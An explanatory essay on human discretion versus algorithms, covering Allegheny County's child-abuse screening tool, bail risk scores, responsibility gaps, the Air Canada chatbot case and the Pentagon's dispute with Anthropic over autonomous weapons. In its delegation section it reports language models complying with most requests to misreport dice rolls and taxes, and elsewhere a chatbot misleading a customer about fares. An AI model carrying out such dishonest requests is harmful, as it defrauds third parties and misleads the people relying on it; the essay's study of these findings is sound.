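When someone phones the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, to say that the children next door are often alone at night, a call worker has to decide whether the county will investigate. An investigation might protect a child or frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. The county must investigate reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse, but it can dismiss many others. Since August 2016, call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20.

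In the first version of the tool, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one statistical model estimated the chance that the authorities would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The developers trained both on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. A score of 20 put a child in the riskiest 5%, and the worker saw the highest score that any child on the call got from either model. The tool only supported the worker's decision. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still dismiss the call with a supervisor's approval.

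The scores drew on hundreds of items in the county's records about everyone connected with the call, including their age and other demographic details, earlier dealings with child welfare, public benefits, criminal and juvenile justice records, and behavioral health. Families who have asked the government for help tend to have more of these records than families who paid a private therapist.

The data behind the score don't include what the caller says. Suppose one caller is a teacher who has watched a child hide food in her bag every Friday for a month, and another is a father in a custody fight who can't say when he last saw the children. If both are calling about the same family, the records and the score are the same, but a good call worker would treat the two calls very differently.

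The tool also predicts abuse only indirectly. The version that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Judges can miss abuse or remove children who would have been safe, so even a perfect forecast of their orders would not perfectly predict harm.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

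After the launch, some of the scores that workers saw were wrong because queries to the live database sometimes returned zero for families who did have a history. Most of the errors were small. Researchers could hardly have shown workers false scores about real children on purpose, so the accident gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare natural experiment. They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

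The workers paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the launch, but afterwards they chose more calls with high scores and fewer with low ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one they saw, and about 30% otherwise. They followed the mandatory label in 66% of cases overall, and in 57% of the cases where it was a mistake.

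The findings of the investigators who then visited the families mostly supported the workers' judgment. Among investigated calls in the same range of displayed scores, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was an underestimate, compared with 15% of the others.

People can evidently catch a machine's mistakes, but they don't necessarily do it by using context that the data leave out. Call workers could open the same records that the tool had misread, so a worker who saw a long family history next to a score of 12 had good reason to distrust the score, even if she heard nothing unusual in the caller's voice. She had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think someone hired afterwards might not do as well.

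Workers were also worse at spotting scores that were too high. In the highest score band, they investigated overestimated calls less often, but in the other bands the difference was much less clear. A score that is too high can send an investigator to the home of a family that doesn't need one.

### Race, with and without the workers

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked whether workers made the tool's decisions fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) compared the decisions workers made using the tool between 2016 and 2018 with those it would have made alone. In April 2022 the county sent the researchers a corrected dataset, and they reran everything and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected figures cover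 only calls that workers were free to dismiss.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap would have been more than twice as wide without the workers. The results were similar in the original data, where the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it.

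Under the simulated rule, the county would have investigated every child the tool labels high-risk, or 58% of all the children, whereas the workers investigated fewer than half. Some of the extra disparity might therefore come from the extra investigations. But if the county had followed a much stricter rule and investigated only the children with a mandatory label, the same data show that it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the workers' gap, so the number of investigations probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

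It is less clear that workers were correcting the tool, since the racial gap in their decisions was almost the same before they had it. They may have recognised and resisted unfair scores, or gone on deciding roughly as they always had. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily better. The workers were right to discount the scores if the records exaggerate the danger to Black children because the authorities have watched their families more closely. But if some of those children really were in more danger, discounting the scores left them without help.

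In the original analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for the workers using it. After the data were corrected, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think anyone can conclude from these data which is more accurate. Even cleaner data would leave a problem, because a decision to investigate can lead to the removal that the tool predicted. If nobody investigates, a removal is much less likely, and the prediction may look wrong even if the child was in danger.

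In a more recent field experiment, researchers gave child-protection workers a risk score and found that racial disparity in investigations fell among low-risk children. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, the best arrangement may be for workers to make the decision with a score in hand, at least for low-risk children.

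### Where the Allegheny tool stands now

Both Allegheny studies used data from the first version of the tool, which the county replaced in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). An independent evaluation of that version, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, also found that the overall rate of investigation hadn't risen, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool seemed to have changed which children the county investigated, and more of those investigated turned out to need help.

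Allegheny County said in May 2024 that it had used the tool since 2016, and its Department of Human Services still had a page about it, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, in August 2026. Call workers keep their discretion. But the county doesn't let families or their lawyers know their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center website. A mother who thinks the records are wrong therefore can't tell whether they affected the decision.

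The data also leave out less than they used to, because a language model can read case notes that older tools couldn't use. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency, using models that could run locally to protect the families' privacy. The models could help track whether a family was making progress towards its goals, but they failed to detect cases whose course called for a social worker's trained judgement, where staff would have most wanted help. The main model, Llama 3.1, is well behind the best models of 2026. A newer one might do better, but it would still miss whatever the social worker noticed and never wrote down.

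### How to compare a judge with a risk score

Bail is a cleaner test because a good decision is easier to define. An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A judge whose released defendants often do either can't defend her decisions by saying she was pursuing another lawful goal.

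The judges saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. An algorithm calculated the scores from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal history. The report also contained facts the algorithm didn't use, including a detailed description of the charges, where the defendant lived, and sometimes an officer's warning that the defendant might harm someone. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

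Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases nearly everyone will usually have more people who miss court than a judge who jails half of them. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Whichever had the lower rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the people released was better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

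The selection problem makes it hard to compare an algorithm with a judge. A defendant in jail can't skip his court date, so nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested, a failure rate of 15%. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, and nine of the 12 failures were among those 70. The judge jailed the other ten. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 9 out of 80 (11%), if all ten would have behaved, to 19 out of 80 (24%), if all ten would have failed, so it could do better than the judge or much worse.

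The court's rota helped to solve this, because which judge a defendant got depended mostly on when he was arrested, so within a given shift the judges saw similar people. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they jailed. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to the point where a judge would release everybody. Their estimate depends partly on that extrapolation, but they got similar results with several other methods. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

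### Most overrides made things worse

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. The 90% estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

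The comparison with releasing everybody reflects just as poorly on the judges. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives little reason to think the judges were jailing the defendants most likely to do either.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. They also tended to treat white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally. They were no more experienced than the others and overruled the algorithm about as often. Their politics, race, gender and legal training made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points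 less likely to be among the better judges.

Better and worse judges treated the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way, but differed in how they treated facts outside it. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, though that charge did predict trouble. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

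The worse judges also reacted to at least one kind of event that had no bearing on the defendants before them. After they were assigned a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the additional defendants denied release were ones the algorithm had rated low-risk, and there was no detectable fall in missed court dates or new arrests.

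The better judges were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and supervision, and less likely to demand money. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, part of these judges' apparent skill at predicting behavior was really skill at helping people, which would be a different reason to value them.

The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper by Angelova and colleagues in 2025 with the same main result. But the city's judges had unusually little chance to learn about the defendant. They generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. An Australian home-care assessor can spend three hours with an applicant, so the result doesn't show that nine out of ten assessors would also do worse than their algorithm.

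### When good reasons pay for bad ones

A judge can have real knowledge and still do harm by overruling an algorithm, because acting on any hunch has a downside. Suppose the algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores out of 1,000. The judge also releases 800, but she jails 50 people the algorithm would have released and releases 50 it would have jailed.

Suppose a judge overrides an algorithm by jailing 50 defendants it would release and releasing 50 it would jail. If 20% of the first group would have missed court or committed a crime, jailing them prevents ten incidents. The defendants the algorithm would jail are riskier, and 30% of them would miss court or commit a crime if released. If she picks her 50 from them at random, releasing them causes 15 incidents, so her overrides lead to five more incidents than following the algorithm would.

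Suppose she has a good reason for releasing 20 of the 50. Perhaps she knows that they have just been given places in a treatment program, and their true risk is only 5%. Those 20 cause one incident. The other 30, whom she releases on a hunch, have the usual 30% risk and cause nine. The total is ten, the same number she prevented, so even with good reasons for 20 of the releases, she has not reduced the number of incidents overall.

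She would do slightly better than the algorithm if she had good reasons in 25 cases and hunches in the other 25. If she had good reasons in only 10 and hunches in 40, she would cause two or three more incidents than the algorithm, and would probably still remember the 10 people she was right about.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but argues that the method of comparison makes them win almost by definition. In Meehl's contest, the expert and the formula chose from a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner reoffends. Both got the same machine-readable data and were judged on their average performance.

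If 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them go on to reoffend, the best forecast from the record alone is 0.7 for each prisoner. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If every prisoner gets the same forecast *p*, the average score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.7, where it equals 0.21. An expert who gives half of them 0.5 and the other half 0.9, without being able to tell who is more likely to reoffend, averages 0.25. The expert can do better than 0.21 only by knowing something that isn't in the record, and Meehl's rules require that the formula gets that information too.

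Recht calls this metrical determinism: how we choose to score the methods determines which one is best. He is largely right about the contest he describes, but even there a real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases, and those estimates can be poor or become outdated.

But this doesn't excuse the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm even though they could use information it didn't have. The algorithm was also only a simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues tried a more advanced algorithm, the share of judges who did worse rose to about 95%.

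Recht also objects to judging decisions by their average results, since the person affected cares about her own case. This is understandable, but the average is made up of such cases. A judge who makes an exception for one defendant will make others, and the people she wrongly jails care about their own cases too.

He is more persuasive when he argues that the average leaves out benefits that doctors and judges often consider. This is a serious problem in child protection, because the tool predicts removal from home, while a call worker may be asking whether a visit would help the family. Stapleton and colleagues found that workers were trying to predict something different from what the tool predicts, and they compare scoring workers on the tool's target to judging players at a game they aren't playing. The objection is much weaker for bail, because the law has already narrowed the aim to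 the outcomes that the researchers measured.

### What an appeal to context has to show

An institution that leaves a decision to a person because context matters makes three claims: the system lacks a relevant fact, the person can see it, and she decides better because of it. People often prove the first claim and assume the other two.

A fact missing from the data usually isn't hard to find, and designers can sometimes add it. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the information that the best judges use. The case against automation is stronger when someone has to be in the room to notice the fact.

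Whether a decision-maker can see what the data leave out depends on the job. A call worker hears the caller, and a home-care assessor may watch the applicant struggle to get out of a chair. A bail judge who decides from a report before the hearing sees little more than what somebody else chose to write down. Letting that judge override an automated recommendation doesn't tell her anything more about the case, and a longer hearing might do more good.

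To show that case workers and judges make good use of facts the data leave out, an institution has to keep count of the results, as Meehl asked. It could track what happens after each override and compare the outcomes with the algorithm's at the same rate of release, investigation or spending. Ideally it would also assign cases to staff at random, because the selection problem arises wherever a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome of the alternative.

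People may know something the data leave out and still not act on it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. Pressure can also push judges toward detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in missed court dates or new arrests. In both studies, judges' decisions shifted for reasons that had little to do with what they knew about the defendant.

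Staff may also ignore a system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which some employment caseworkers got a tool that recommended the most suitable program for each jobseeker, but largely disregarded it. Measuring only the accuracy of the recommendations would not have shown whether they helped anyone find work.

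A court that wanted to let only the good judges overrule the bail algorithm would probably struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many good judges there were, but even with more than three years of cases, their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. They suggest teaching judges to pay attention to what the better ones consider, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail, and giving them regular feedback on the people they released. A court could try this with half of its judges and compare their overrides with everyone else's a year later.

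## Experiments on responsibility when people delegate to machines

Bail judges may be more lenient when an algorithm can share the blame. Researchers have used experiments with dice to test whether other people also behave differently when they hand a task to a machine.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

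### Rules, examples and goals

The first experiment randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to report them. People who gave the program explicit rules had to state what it should report for each possible roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". People who used example data chose whether the program would learn from past reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. People who gave it a general goal set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

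| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, with example data | about 50% |
| Through a program, with a general goal | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The first experiment assigned people at random, so its result can't be explained by dishonest people choosing to delegate.

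Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for more money without saying how the program should get it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who gave explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Those people had to spell out every lie.

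The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, and some participants may have picked the middle because it seemed moderate. The researchers got the same main results when they compared the reported totals, but a middle setting also raises the total, so this check doesn't rule out that some people were just choosing the middle. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

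Institutions often give machines general goals. The nursery owner would probably never write a rule that cancels a child's place because her father is in hospital, but she might well tell her software to recover as many fees as possible and not ask how. Köbis and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing algorithms that were told to maximise profit and urged drivers to move around to create an artificial shortage and raise fares.

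### Who refuses to cheat

The third set of experiments replaced the dial with ordinary written instructions. Each of 390 people wrote instructions for a human and separate instructions for a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. They didn't ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human.

Another 975 people were asked to carry out the instructions, and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. Many of them still refused to cheat, but when the researchers gave the requests for full cheating to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Giving humans the instructions meant for machines, and machines those meant for humans, made no real difference.

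In a more realistic version, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied less often in this task, carrying out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the dice and tax tasks, humans complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

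Warnings helped, but the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's own message. This isn't much use in practice, since a person who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. General reminders about fairness, which a company could apply to every task at once, worked less well.

These experiments have several limits. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. They were Americans recruited online, and lying put neither their careers nor their relationships with colleagues at risk. A benefits official who sets a savings target has more to gain and more to lose. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) nevertheless predicts, but does not show, that dishonesty will rise as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to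 please the user. It calls for research into safeguards, both in the design of these agents and in how people control them while they run.

The result about refusal seems to matter most for institutions. An improper order has usually had to pass through clerks and junior managers, some of whom refuse or ask for it in writing. A department that replaces them with software loses this informal check, even if the software follows its instructions perfectly.

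### The responsibility gap

In the dice experiments it's obvious who is responsible for the cheating, because somebody asked for it. Philosophers have worried more about harms that nobody asked for. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which no person can fairly answer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
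2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The operating manual tells the user what the machine will do, so the user is responsible when it works as described and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

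One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower, and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer says the lift has rewritten its own settings since installation. The lift isn't broken, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

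In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to the hardest case, lethal force. He considers whether the designers, the officer who ordered the machine's use or the machine itself could be held responsible. He argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fairly we can blame the designers or the officer, and that nobody can punish a machine. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow also assumes that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Matthias doesn't need this moral premise, and he thought that giving up learning machines altogether was unrealistic.

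The argument is more or less valid, but it covers fewer cases than people tend to assume. The Australian home-care algorithm doesn't change its own rules between applicants, and neither does a program that counts overdue days. When nobody answers for decisions like these, it is because of arrangements that the institution made and could change.

Even for machines that do learn, the third step is too quick to infer that people who can't predict a particular act don't have enough control. Someone who lets a badly trained dog off the lead in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, or whether it will bite anyone. We blame her anyway, because she knew the kind of thing that might happen and let the dog go. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

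### Is the person who deploys it answerable?

The natural reply to the responsibility gap is that whoever chose to use the machine has to answer for what it does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for the machine's actions in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people who don't carry out every act themselves.

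If someone volunteers in advance to accept responsibility for whatever a machine does, there is somebody to hold accountable. But it may not be fair to punish her for something she couldn't have prevented, which was Sparrow's original objection. The arrangement might also be bad policy if it let a department deploy whatever it liked by finding one senior official close to retirement who was willing to sign.

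Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), avoids this difficulty by separating answering for a harm from being blamed for it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened. On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she is not at fault, when she caused it or helped to cause it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

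If a self-driving lorry hits the child instead, the engineers, the testers and the user may all meet these conditions, so there may be many answerable people rather than none. On this view, each is fully answerable, because responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it.

Kiener says such an answer can be short, and "I did my best, but I failed" may sometimes be enough. That might be right for a grieving family who want the driver to acknowledge them, but it wouldn't satisfy a woman whose benefits have stopped and who needs someone to find the mistake and restart the payments. Having many answerable people can make this harder, because each of them can sincerely send her to the next. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many people is the real practical difficulty.

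### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people sometimes wrongly blame a human operator for the failure of a system she barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected and left two fairly junior pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

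The cockpit's design made this harder to work out. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right move, but each time a pilot did it, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

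French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the way the system gave feedback, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours watching a computer fly, which is poor preparation for taking over in an emergency.

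The pilots made a terrible mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough knowledge and time to recover, but argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control. She doesn't oppose autopilots, and says that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases can't show how often operators take unfair blame, and she gives one where they didn't. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

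An experiment on self-driving cars gives some support to her account. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had, the machine got less of the blame. This puts anyone who supervises software at a disadvantage, because failing to catch its error looks like a mistake of their own. However, participants were only reading about imaginary crashes, and jurors in a real case may judge differently.

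The Australian health department responded similarly to wrong home-care results, pointing to what assessors had typed in. An institution that keeps a person in the process for accountability should check that she isn't there only to take the blame.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals can order someone to pay without first settling these philosophical questions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, then applied for the refund. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

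The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

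Rivers could apply an old legal test without knowing how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never told him. He asked whether the airline owed its customer a duty of care, whether the chatbot's statement was misleading, whether the airline had been careless, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money.

The case is a small precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP, and its ruling isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. The test also depends on carelessness, so a company that had checked its chatbot thoroughly might have won, and the customer would have borne the loss. But the case shows that the law can still hold someone liable when a machine is involved.

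### Paying for a mistake and correcting it

Moffatt got the money about fifteen months after first asking for it. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The representative knew what had gone wrong but either couldn't authorise a refund or chose not to.

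Paying compensation can also be cheaper than fixing the problem. Suppose a company's chatbot misleads a thousand customers, each of whom loses $650, and one in fifty goes to a tribunal and wins $812. The company pays about $16,000 for mistakes that cost its customers $650,000, which gives it little reason to change the chatbot. Nobody has had to explain the error to the other 980 customers, most of whom may not know about it.

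For many decisions, paying compensation later is a poor substitute for correcting the result in time. Refunding fees won't give a child back her nursery place once another family has it, and a payment to an old man's estate comes too late to get him the help he needed with dressing. The people affected need somebody who can find out what happened and change the result while it still matters. An insurer or a software supplier may be able to pay, but usually can't do either.

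Before an institution automates a decision, it should be able to name who must explain it, who can change it and which person or body bears the consequence if it is wrong. These can be different people, but each needs enough information and power to do the job. Otherwise, naming them only identifies whom to blame. The person who explains a result has to be able to see what produced it, and the person who changes it has to be allowed to depart from the system's output. The consequence should fall on whoever chose the system or set its goal, because they could have chosen differently.

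Home care in Australia does badly on this test because neither the assessor nor the delegate can change a result that follows from correct answers. The nursery's owner could do better with very little effort by telling parents to call her directly, looking at the family's history when they do, and holding the place for a week before giving it to anyone else.

An institution can also test how it corrects errors before anyone depends on the system. It could invent a case that the system is bound to get wrong, have someone complain through the usual process, and time how long the complaint takes to reach a person who can correct the decision.

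## Autonomous weapons and the dispute over "all lawful uses"

An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person before anyone can correct it, so the decision to attack seems among the least suited to automation. American policy nevertheless allows the military to build and use weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute over such weapons with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military, but not for use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not forbid uses that the law allows.

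People on both sides tended to conflate two questions: whether a machine should decide whom to attack, and who is entitled to rule this out when the law doesn't.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The main U.S. rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

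The categories depend on what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person picks the target, and the weapon may then find its own way there, as some guided missiles do. An operator-supervised weapon picks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, though that person may have only seconds to act. Once switched on, a fully autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without further human action.

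Every such weapon has to be designed to leave the people in charge with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy any tank they find in a particular stretch of desert over the next two hours. She has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, and that might well meet the requirement. But she can't know whether a crew will be trying to surrender when a drone arrives.

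Three senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Testers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. If machine learning changes how it behaves, testers must test it again, which should narrow the responsibility gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow.

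Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review, because a person choosing each target would often be too slow. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", although the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, and this could be the largest gap. Suppose software studies drone footage and lists 200 buildings to bomb, and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, spending three seconds on each building. The missiles would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person formally selected every target, but automation bias may have led her to accept most of the software's choices. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The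 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Either change could affect language models like Claude, which seem much more likely to be used to sort intelligence than to steer missiles.

The directive is also department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as long as it tells the defense committees within 30 days. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A week later Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version cut back testing or human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by late November.

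### From a contract to a blacklist

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to Anthropic's court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

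Hegseth turned the demand into a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. Other AI companies accepted lawful-use terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later appeal ruling, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

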